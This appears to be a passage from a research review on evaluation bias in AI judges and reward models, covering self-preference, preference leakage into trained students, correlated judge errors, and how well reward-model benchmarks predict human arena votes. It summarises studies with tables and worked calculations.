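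The extra 3.3 points matches the rough estimate from the AlpacaFarm models only by coincidence. With a little over 1,000 comparisons in each set, the true figure could be close to zero or twice as large. The training mix also contained human labels, which would dilute any effect of GPT-4's labels. Even so, this estimate is more believable than the 10.8 to 19.2 points in NVIDIA's table, because the model and the test questions stay the same and only the training changes. A three-point advantage could still reverse the order of two leading models.

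A precise answer would need more pairs on which GPT-4 and people disagree. If c is about 0.8 and two reward models differ by 0.1, detecting the difference four times out of five would take around 250 disputed pairs. That means about 1,700 pairs in total if GPT-4 and people disagree on 15% of them. At that rate, RewardBench's 37 MT-Bench Hard items would contain about six disputed pairs. Researchers could look for more in the benchmarks FLASK and BiGGen Bench, which have ratings from both people and GPT-4, according to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025).

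## Does a judge favor models trained on its own preferences?

An AI judge can also inflate scores when it grades a trained policy model's answers. If the judge supplied the training data, the policy model may have learned to write in a way that this judge rates more highly than people or other judges do. Li and colleagues named this effect preference leakage and found that it is often large when a model learns by imitating the judge's own answers. The effect was much smaller in their one test of a model that learned only from the judge's choices between answers, which is the kind of data that reward models learn from.

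### When a judge grades its own answers

Researchers first studied a simpler case, in which the judge grades its own answers. Zheng and colleagues compared each model's win rate under an AI judge with its win rate under human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. But the judges also favored some other models, and the team had too little data to decide whether self-preference was real. They noted that a controlled test is difficult because it requires rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

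In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether judges prefer their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize news articles, then showed each model pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified theirs more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

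The team could detect bias without human verdicts. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were both fair, the rate at which GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's and the rate at which GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's would add up to 100%. The total exceeded 100% for every pair of models.

The evidence that judges prefer their own text because they recognize it is weaker. When Panickssery and colleagues labeled each summary with the other writer's name, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary with their own name on it. This happened on only one of the two news datasets, and Llama 2 showed no clear change on either.

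A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated deserved preference from bias by using questions with checkable answers. On 500 mathematics problems, they looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but they were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

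Favoritism may not fully explain that 86%, because a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to notice that a solution is wrong, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the extra preference for the judge's own answer as bias. Across 37,448 comparisons, this bias was 10.4% of what the older method had measured.

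Some bias survived the correction. Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own wrong answers on the mathematics problems fell from 54% to 20%, though only 20 problems qualified for the test. GPT-4 no longer preferred its own inferior summaries and instead favored other models' inferior summaries by about 18 to 23 points. This last result relies on GPT-5, another AI judge from the same company, to identify the inferior summaries.

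Newer models show a similar pattern. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) gives uncorrected scores for ten judges. GPT-5.5 rated its own work 0.86 points higher than other models' work and Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 points higher, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappears under controlled conditions.

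### Answers from the same model family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied how judges from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) grade other models from their own family. No model judged its own answers. To avoid mistaking better answers for bias, the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Every family received more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs didn't reduce the effect. A simpler comparison, of each judge's support for its own family and for the others, made Qwen look the most biased, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best.

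Much of the family effect was related to how predictable the text was. A language model assigns a probability to each word in a text, and text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, as text from other families. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove predictability causes the effect. If judges favor predictable text, they should also favor a model that has learned to write like them.

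Not every study finds that judges favor models from their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores and the average score from judges outside the family, and found no significant preference for any of three models' answers. The largest difference was 0.035 standard deviations.

### How to measure preference leakage

Preference leakage occurs when a student model, trained on data that another AI model generated, scores higher with a judge related to the data generator than with an equally capable unrelated judge. Li and colleagues count a judge as related if it is the same model as the generator, if one was developed from the other or from its output, or if both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

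For the main experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B separately on each set of answers, producing six student models. They started from the versions without chat training because the chat versions might already have learned from other language models' answers. Students built on the same base model then competed in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by the three models that had written the training answers.

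Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. For two models i and j, the leakage score is

score = ½ × [(W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j)]

where A(i) is the average of the win rates that the two judges give to student i, and A(j) is the same average for student j. The score is positive if the judges tend to favor their own students. These are the results for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini on AlpacaEval 2.0:

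| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The averages are 45.95% for GPT-4o's student and 54.05% for Gemini's. Each judge puts its own student 9.15 points above the average, so the score is

½ × (9.15 / 45.95 + 9.15 / 54.05) = ½ × (19.9% + 16.9%) = 18.4%

When the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score equals the difference, in percentage points, between the win rates the two judges give a student. Here the judges' win rates for GPT-4o's student differ by 18.3 points, which is almost equal to the score.

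The formula treats the midpoint between the judges as neutral, so it can't show whether both are biased by nine points or only one is biased, by 18. To find out, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 of the questions. Measured against the annotators' majority vote, Gemini favored its students most, GPT-4o less and LLaMA least.

### Large effects for some pairs of judges and none for others

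The table shows leakage scores averaged over the two benchmarks, including later tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
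| LLaMA 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The scores are highest for pairs that include Gemini, which fits the human check. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and LLaMA are harder to interpret, because the two judges may judge each other's students fairly or may share the same preferences. For example, if both overrated one student's long answers by ten points, their verdicts would match and the leakage score would be zero.

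The exact percentages are also somewhat unstable. Rewording the judges' instructions raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard, but lowered it only slightly on AlpacaEval, from 18.4% to 16.5%. Still, the effect for this pair on Arena-Hard is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

Leakage grew steadily with the share of the judge's text in the training data, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared. Smaller student models generally showed more leakage than larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because small models mostly pick up features that recur throughout the data, such as its format.

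### Imitating a judge's answers and learning from its choices

The student models so far had learned to reproduce a judge's answers, whereas a reward model learns only which of two answers the judge preferred. One of Li and colleagues' experiments came closer to this. They first trained Mistral-7B on human-written answers, then had GPT-4o and Gemini each choose between two answers to every prompt. They used DPO to train a separate copy of the model on each judge's choices.

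| How the student learned | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the judge's answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| DPO on the judge's choices | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four sample answers in the prompt, no training | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

Leakage from the judge's choices was less than a quarter of the leakage from its answers. This makes sense, because an answer of several hundred words shows the judge's tone, layout and phrasing. A choice shows only which of two answers the judge preferred, so the student has to learn the judge's preferences from thousands of choices.

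For AI-labeled reward models, 5.2% is therefore a better guide than 23.6%. If the two students were about evenly matched, 5.2% means a gap of about five points between the judges, or 2.6 points of inflation for each student if the fair result lies midway between the judges' results. That is close to the roughly three points that AI-labeled reward models seem to gain on AI-labeled test items. The two figures measure different things, but both suggest that learning a judge's choices gives a model a small advantage.

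The DPO experiment offers only indirect evidence about reward models, because Li and colleagues didn't train one. They measured how judges rated the answers a student model wrote, whereas an accuracy test measures how well a reward model chooses between existing answers. They also tried DPO with only one base model and one pair of judges. Since rewording the instructions moved another score by ten points, the true figure for DPO could be well above or below 5.2%.

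DPO may also have changed the student less than imitation did, which would have made any effect on its style smaller too. A policy model optimized heavily against a reward model could shift much further toward the judge's preferences. If training with GPT-4o and with Gemini both made students write longer answers, that shared effect would not show up in the score.

Training on real preference datasets often mixes learning from a judge's writing with learning from its preferences. In UltraFeedback and Nectar, GPT-4 wrote some of the answers as well as judging them. Where it preferred its own answer, DPO would push the student toward GPT-4's writing as well as its preferences, and a reward model trained on the same pair would learn to score such writing highly. Leakage from these datasets could therefore exceed 5.2%.

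### Judges related to the data producer

A common precaution is to judge with a different model from the one that produced the training data, often one from the same company. In Li and colleagues' tests with imitated answers, this reduced leakage but didn't remove it. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it fell to 2.8%.

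The older judges' low score may reflect weaker ability rather than greater fairness. Weak judges make more random mistakes, which pull every win rate toward 50% and shrink the gap between any two judges. To separate the effect of ability from the effect of a judge's relation to the data, the researchers would have needed equally weak judges that were unrelated to the data.

Much more of the leakage remains when data passes through another model. Li and colleagues used the first students to write new answers, then trained fresh copies of Mistral on those answers. The fresh copies were not trained on any text written by GPT-4o or Gemini, yet the leakage score was 19.3% with answers to the same prompts and 22.3% with answers to different prompts. A developer could therefore train on an open model's answers without knowing that the model had picked up its style from the judge.

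### What the judge responds to

The judges did not seem to recognize their students, the models trained on their data. When asked which of two answers came from its student, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and LLaMA 30%, compared with 50% for guessing. But a small text classifier was right 82% of the time when identifying which of the three models had taught a student. The students' answers therefore had a recognizable style, which the judges could favor without being able to identify its source.

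To see which features mattered, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the students' answers to neutralize their style, format or wording while keeping the meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge.

| Version of the answers | GPT and Gemini | LLaMA and Gemini | GPT and LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style neutralized | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
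| Format neutralized | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording neutralized | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Neutralizing style or format nearly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini. The three reductions for that pair add up to 22.5 points, more than the original score, so the rewrites probably changed more than one feature at a time. Most of the leakage between LLaMA and Gemini remained after every rewrite, so surface features may explain only part of it. Mathematics questions, where style has little to do with which answer is right, had the least leakage of any question type.

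### Calibrating the judge

Li and colleagues also tried to correct a biased judge. They collected pairs of answers with human verdicts, treated GPT-4 as the judge, and measured what they call error bias:

error bias = (share of the other model's human-awarded wins that the judge gave to the target) − (share of the target's human-awarded wins that the judge gave to the other model)

A judge that makes mistakes equally often in both directions scores zero. GPT-4 scored 17.8. Warning it in the prompt to be impartial raised the score slightly, to 18.3, and paraphrasing the text raised it to 18.7. Asking it to reason step by step lowered it to 15.6.

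Contextual calibration worked best, lowering error bias to 7.3. It estimates the judge's bias from a separate set of similar comparisons and adjusts each new verdict to offset it. A simpler version that applied the same adjustment to every verdict raised error bias to 20.7, so the judge's bias probably varies with the kind of comparison.

These figures may not measure preference leakage. The paper's main text describes pairs that include an answer from one of GPT-4's students, such as the chatbots Vicuna and Alpaca. Its appendix describes pairs that compare GPT-4's answer with a student's, with GPT-4 as the target. If the appendix is right, the 17.8 figure measures how much GPT-4 favors itself over its students.

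The measure can also be positive for a judge with no favorites. If GPT-4's answers beat Vicuna's in most pairs, an unsure judge will be right more often if it leans toward GPT-4's answer, and most of its mistakes will then be in the pairs Vicuna won. The result is good evidence that calibration can make a judge's errors more balanced, but not that it removes leakage.

### Weak evidence from leaderboards

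Li and colleagues compared models' ranks on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 judges, with their ranks on Chatbot Arena, where people vote. Three versions of Vicuna, which they count as students of GPT models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. The researchers conclude that leakage has a substantial effect on real leaderboards, and a larger one than self-preference.

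Differences this small are too common to support that conclusion. Even if the two rankings of 41 models had a correlation of 0.98, the figure AlpacaEval's developers report, a typical model's two positions would differ by about 2.4 places. The shift of 1.33 places for three closely related models is smaller than that. The human voters could also have ranked Vicuna lower for reasons unrelated to its training data.

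### Why an unrelated judge may not be neutral

Leakage scores miss any bias that the judges share, and choosing judges from different companies only weakly guarantees that they are independent. Kim and colleagues studied how often two models give the same wrong answer. Among the 71 models that answered their set of about 14,000 questions, coming from the same company raised this rate by 2.2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5 points. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

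Shared mistakes can affect a judge's scores as strongly as belonging to the same model family. In one example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order. Judges also favored models from other families that made similar mistakes, though the researchers point out that the evidence is correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it less capable.

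The problem may be greater among the most capable judges. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench 2. The three judges were 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Across six leading models, errors were about as closely correlated between judges from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

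Some of these shared errors could be mistakes in the gold labels. Suppose 5% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently misjudged about 3% of pairs. The judges would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of a little under 0.6, because they would all be marked wrong on the same mislabeled pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among their small open models, but those models make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels would matter much less.

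The causes of the shared errors remain unclear. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation on RewardBench 2 barely changed when they adjusted for how hard the pairs were for the small models. A short round of preference training on three small models slightly reduced their correlation, so such training doesn't explain the leading models' high correlation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists other possible causes, including similar training data, overly literal reading of the instructions and a shared tendency to avoid top marks, but its data can't distinguish between them.

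A weaker judge can be more independent. The small open models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. But the small models were wrong on about a third of the pairs, so a researcher who chose one as an unrelated judge would get many more mistakes while avoiding a shared bias.

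## Do high scores carry over to human votes?

AI-labeled reward models match human choices fairly well on older test sets but less well on recent arena votes. It is harder to predict whether they will help produce chatbots that people like. In the largest experiment to test this with arena votes, reward models that scored higher on RewardBench tended to produce less popular chatbots. The source of their training labels explained little of the difference.

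### Agreement with older human labels

RewardBench includes four older collections of human preferences, and Lambert and colleagues average the results on them into a single score. Anthropic Helpful contains crowdworkers' choices between chatbot answers, and HHH has 221 comparisons that test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. SHP comes from online forums, and the fourth collection contains comparisons of summaries.

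Starling-RM-34B, the reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings, averaged 71.4% on these sets, none of which were in its training data. Three later versions of GPT-4 averaged between 70.9% and 73.6% as judges. A reward model trained on GPT-4's choices can therefore match people's choices about as often as GPT-4 models do.

The table compares Starling with GPT-4 Turbo and three other reward models.

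| Model | Source of training preferences | Anthropic Helpful | HHH | SHP | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | GPT-4 | 66.4% | 87.3% | 67.1% | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | not applicable | 68.3% | 91.4% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 73.6% |
| UltraRM-13b | GPT-4 and people | 66.9% | 79.6% | 75.8% | 69.4% | 72.9% |
| OpenLLaMA 3B trained on HH-RLHF | people | 75.7% | 65.6% | 63.1% | 58.1% | 65.6% |
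| SteamSHP-XL | people | 63.3% | 63.8% | 79.6% | 53.2% | 65.0% |

The two models trained on human labels each do best on the collection that resembles their training data. The OpenLLaMA model beats Starling by nine points on Anthropic Helpful, which comes from the same project as its training pairs, but trails it on the other three. SteamSHP-XL leads by 12 points on SHP but trails on the other three. So a test labeled by people can favor a model trained on the same people's preferences, much as a test labeled by GPT-4 can favor a model trained on GPT-4's preferences. UltraRM had this advantage too, because its training data included parts of three of these collections.

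Starling's higher average rules out the most pessimistic view of AI labels, that a reward model trained on them learns little beyond the judge's quirks. It doesn't show that GPT-4's labels are better than human ones, because Starling is also far larger than the two models trained on human labels, and its training data is newer.

The result doesn't extend to every model trained on GPT-4's preferences. When Lambert and colleagues tested the chatbots Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta as reward models, the chatbots averaged only 53.5% and 52.2%, barely better than guessing. Both had been trained on UltraFeedback with DPO. Most other DPO models also scored poorly on these sets, whereas UltraRM, a conventional reward model trained partly on the same data, scored well. The low scores are therefore more likely due to the training method than to GPT-4's labels.

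### Agreement with arena votes

Answers from newer models are harder to tell apart. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), whose main part is 16,038 arena votes on answers from 20 leading models. The researchers deliberately avoided using AI judges for gold labels. They measured how often each reward model or AI judge picked the same answer as the voter, leaving out ties. With this many votes, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about one percentage point.

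| Model | All votes | Votes in which the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 67.7% | 52.7% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 39.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 54.7% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Starling-RM-7B | 58.9% | 38.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 54.5% |

On the older sets, Starling-RM-34B was within about two points of GPT-4 Turbo. On the human votes, it trails GPT-4o by almost five points, although GPT-4o is newer than the model that labeled Starling's training data. Always picking the longer answer would match 59.8% of the votes, about three points less than Starling.

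Length also seems to account for many of Starling's mistakes. When voters preferred the shorter answer, Starling agreed with them only 39% of the time. Its developers had warned that it would probably favor longer answers because GPT-4 did. But GPT-4o, a later version of that judge, agreed with voters on more than half of these pairs, so Starling either exaggerated GPT-4's preference for longer answers or learned it from an older, more biased version.

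Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which NVIDIA trained on human labels, shows the opposite pattern. When the shorter answer won, it was the most accurate of the models Frick and colleagues tested, yet its overall accuracy was slightly below that of the length rule. Arena voters like long answers, so a reward model that gives less weight to length matches fewer of their votes, whether or not its judgments are better.

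PPE's second part removes the influence of voters' tastes by using questions whose answers can be checked with a program or an answer key. Four language models each answered questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following 32 times. Frick and colleagues then measured how well a reward model's scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Starling-RM-34B scored 0.584 and Nemotron 0.605, again a small difference. Athene-RM-70B scored highest, at 0.682.

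### Nine reward models, nine chatbots and 12,190 votes

Agreement with voters matters mainly because developers want reward models that produce better chatbots. Frick and colleagues tested this directly by training a separate copy of the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine popular reward models that had scored well on RewardBench. They then asked arena visitors which copies they preferred.

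The untrained Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Arena users had written 7,000 of the prompts, and the rest came from two sets of questions with known answers. Each reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, its highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The researchers used the same random ranks for all nine reward models, then trained a copy of Llama on each resulting set of pairs with DPO. The copies therefore differed only in the reward model used to select their training pairs.

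For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena showed visitors answers from these copies and from three unmodified Llama models. The 12,190 blind votes gave these scores:

| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on PPE's votes | Arena score | 95% interval | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 1209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 1203 |
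| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 1201 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 1197 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 1185 |
| None (untrained Llama-3.1-8B) | not applicable | 1178 | 1168–1187 | 1177 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 1171 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 |
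| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 1170 |

The other two unmodified models were the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 1228, and the older Llama-3-8B, which scored 1152.

Only the top four reward models clearly improved the chatbot. The interval for the copy trained with ArmoRM overlaps with the untrained model's, and the four lowest-scoring copies were two to six points below the untrained model, which is well within the noise. Even the largest gain was modest. The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B led the untrained model by 38 points, which means it would beat that model about 55% of the time. Style control, which adjusts for voters' taste for length and formatting, reduces that lead to 32 points and leaves the overall order almost unchanged.

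### Which scores predicted the votes

Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores tended to go with lower arena scores. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which was almost level with the benchmark's leader in October 2024, did not improve the chatbot trained with it.

The negative correlation doesn't mean that doing well on RewardBench makes a reward model worse. Frick and colleagues chose their nine models from near the top of the benchmark, where scores are close together and small differences easily reverse. A comparison that included weak reward models might well show a positive correlation. But a developer choosing among leading models is comparing scores in this same narrow range, where RewardBench did not help identify the better model.

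Accuracy on individual arena votes was the best predictor of the results, while measures of how well a reward model ranked the 20 PPE models had almost no correlation with them. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of any reward model on individual votes, yet its ranking of the 20 models had the highest rank correlation with the voters' ranking, at 95%. This is direct evidence that a high correlation between leaderboards is a poor guide to the quality of training labels.

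Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories, such as mathematics or coding, predicted the human votes better than its average score did. They suggest that a chatbot can exploit any area where its reward model is inaccurate.

PPE's scores have a reported correlation of 0.77 with the arena results. With only nine models, the standard formula gives a wide range for the true correlation, which could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of metrics and categories, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to overstate the true one.

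The result also depends heavily on two models. In the table above, the correlation between accuracy on all votes and arena score is 0.71, but it falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models. Four of the paper's nine authors had also helped to develop Athene. They could not have influenced the blind votes, but Athene may have learned from data that resembles what arena users ask and like. If so, its success on both PPE and the arena would show that it fits arena users well, but would be weaker evidence that PPE can identify good reward models in general.

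OffsetBias is the clearest case in which accuracy on votes failed to predict the arena result. It matched fewer votes than the length rule did, yet it produced one of the four chatbots that clearly improved. Accuracy on PPE's checkable questions was a better guide in this case, since OffsetBias picked the correct answer in 64% of pairs, second among the nine reward models to Athene-RM-70B's 69%. Across all nine, accuracy on checkable questions correlates at about 0.6 with the arena scores, only slightly below the correlation for accuracy on votes. Frick and colleagues found that style control slightly weakened the correlations based on votes and left those based on correctness unchanged. This suggests that accuracy on votes partly predicts voters' taste in style.

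### Who labeled the nine models' training data

If AI labels taught reward models to please AI judges at people's expense, human-labeled reward models should have produced the most popular chatbots. The experiment can't test this properly, because most of the nine learned from both kinds of label:

- **People:** Nemotron-4-340B-Reward learned from HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA built from human annotations.
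- **People and AI:** The two Skywork models learned mostly from labels by ArmoRM, with some from people. ArmoRM and the two InternLM2 models also learned from mixtures. The OffsetBias model combines older preference data with pairs that GPT-4 helped to write and check.
- **Unclear:** Frick and colleagues don't say who labeled the training data for the two Athene models.

None of the nine reward models is known to have learned from AI labels alone. Only one learned from human labels alone, and it came last. The chatbot trained with it scored 1172, compared with 1200 for the one trained with OffsetBias, and their intervals don't overlap.

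This result contradicts the claim that human labels produce the chatbots people prefer, but it doesn't support the opposite claim. The two InternLM2 reward models come from the same developer, yet their chatbots finished 31 points apart, with the smaller reward model's chatbot ahead. That gap is larger than the one between Nemotron and OffsetBias. Since two related reward models can differ this much, comparing one human-labeled model with one partly AI-labeled model can't isolate the effect of the labels.

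Nemotron's insensitivity to length doesn't explain its result. If its chatbot had lost because it wrote shorter or plainer answers, style control should have raised its score relative to the others. But the chatbot was six points behind the untrained model before the adjustment and seven points behind after it.

Frick and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the experiment, which used one base model, nine reward models and one training method, DPO. Here, DPO trained the chatbot on answers that the base model wrote before training began, so the chatbot could not find new kinds of answers that its reward model overrates. A reward model that had copied an AI judge's mistakes could therefore do more damage under PPO, where the chatbot writes new answers throughout training.

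The experiment also does not directly measure whether win rates are inflated, because it compares the chatbots only by human votes. Even if it shows that a reward model failed to please people, it cannot show that an AI judge would have missed the failure.

### Chatbots trained on AI preferences

Some released chatbots have both AI-judged scores and a place on Chatbot Arena's public leaderboard. Comparing these chatbots gives weaker evidence, because chatbots from different developers differ in much more than their preference labels.

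Starling-LM-7B-alpha, trained with a reward model that learned from GPT-4, scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude 2 on MT-Bench. Arena voters placed it well below Claude 2, but slightly above Openchat 3.5, the chatbot it was built from. Zephyr-7B-beta scored higher on MT-Bench than Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size, but ranked below it in the arena.

Gemma-2-9B-SimPO is the best example of a gain that carried over to human votes. Its developers trained Google's Gemma-2-9B chatbot with SimPO, a method similar to DPO, on response pairs that ArmoRM had labeled. Its AI-judged win rates rose sharply, and arena voters also ranked it above the original chatbot.

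In these cases, the AI-judged scores correctly showed that preference training had improved a chatbot. They were less reliable for comparing a small, heavily tuned chatbot with a larger one from another developer. Three chatbots are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the AlpacaFarm experiments, in which simulated judges ranked training methods well but misjudged the size of the differences.

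Starling's successor, Starling-LM-7B-beta, also did well with voters. Frick and colleagues included it among the 20 models they chose for PPE based on popularity and strong arena results. But in their experiment, ArmoRM, the labeler behind Gemma-2-9B-SimPO's gains, raised Llama's arena score by only 11 points. The same reward model can evidently help one chatbot much more than another.

### Newer human-labeled reward models

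In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison of datasets. They collected more than 40,000 human preferences. Annotators had relevant degrees for science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. They trained reward models on these preferences and on three earlier datasets, starting each one from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

They tested the results on JudgeBench's pairs of correct and incorrect answers and on RM-Bench. For RM-Bench's chat questions, GPT-4o writes a good answer, the bad answer is a copy with an error as small as one word, and people check both. The benchmark also varies the length and formatting of the answers to test whether a reward model scores a polished wrong answer higher than a plain right one.

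| Training data | Who labeled it | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English subsets | people | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual subset | people | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3, code subset | people | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | people | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | people and AI | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Preference | people and AI | 73.6% | 64.9% |

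Human-labeled data does better in most of these comparisons. HelpSteer2-Preference, with about 9,000 pairs, beats the much larger Skywork-Preference by 3.7 points on both benchmarks. This supports the NVIDIA team's claim that careful human labels are worth their cost. The benchmarks' gold labels don't come from GPT-4's preferences.

But the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, and these differences seem to matter at least as much as who did the labeling. Reward models trained on different parts of HelpSteer3, all labeled by people, score from 73.5% to 82.4% on RM-Bench. The model trained on the code subset scores lowest, level with the one trained on Skywork-Preference. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so each score on it is uncertain by about five points either way.

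The human labels had biases of their own, so removing AI judges from the labeling doesn't by itself remove a preference for length. The reward model trained on the English subsets picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was long and the correct one was concise. The multilingual model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

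The human labels didn't always favor correctness, either. Wang and colleagues asked the code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked. A reward model trained only on those annotators' preferences scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, close to guessing, because those questions test only whether the code is right. The annotators may still have followed NVIDIA's instructions exactly.

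### When only AI judges score the result

Wang and colleagues then used two of their reward models and an older NVIDIA one to train the Llama chatbot. The method, REINFORCE Leave One Out, has the chatbot write several answers to each prompt and rewards each answer according to how far its score exceeds the average of the others.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Trained chatbot on MT-Bench | Trained chatbot on Arena-Hard |
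|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English subsets | 79.9% | 73.7% | 9.24 | 87.0% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual subset | 82.4% | 69.4% | 8.81 | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 70.7% | 66.9% | 9.04 | 80.7% |
| No further training | not applicable | not applicable | 8.29 | 62.4% |

The multilingual reward model had the highest score on RM-Bench but produced the smallest gains. The older NVIDIA model scored almost 12 points lower on RM-Bench, but its chatbot did better on both AI-judged tests. The reward model trained on the English subsets, which was much more sensitive to length, produced the best results. Its chatbot beat GPT-4o, which scored 79.3%, on Arena-Hard.

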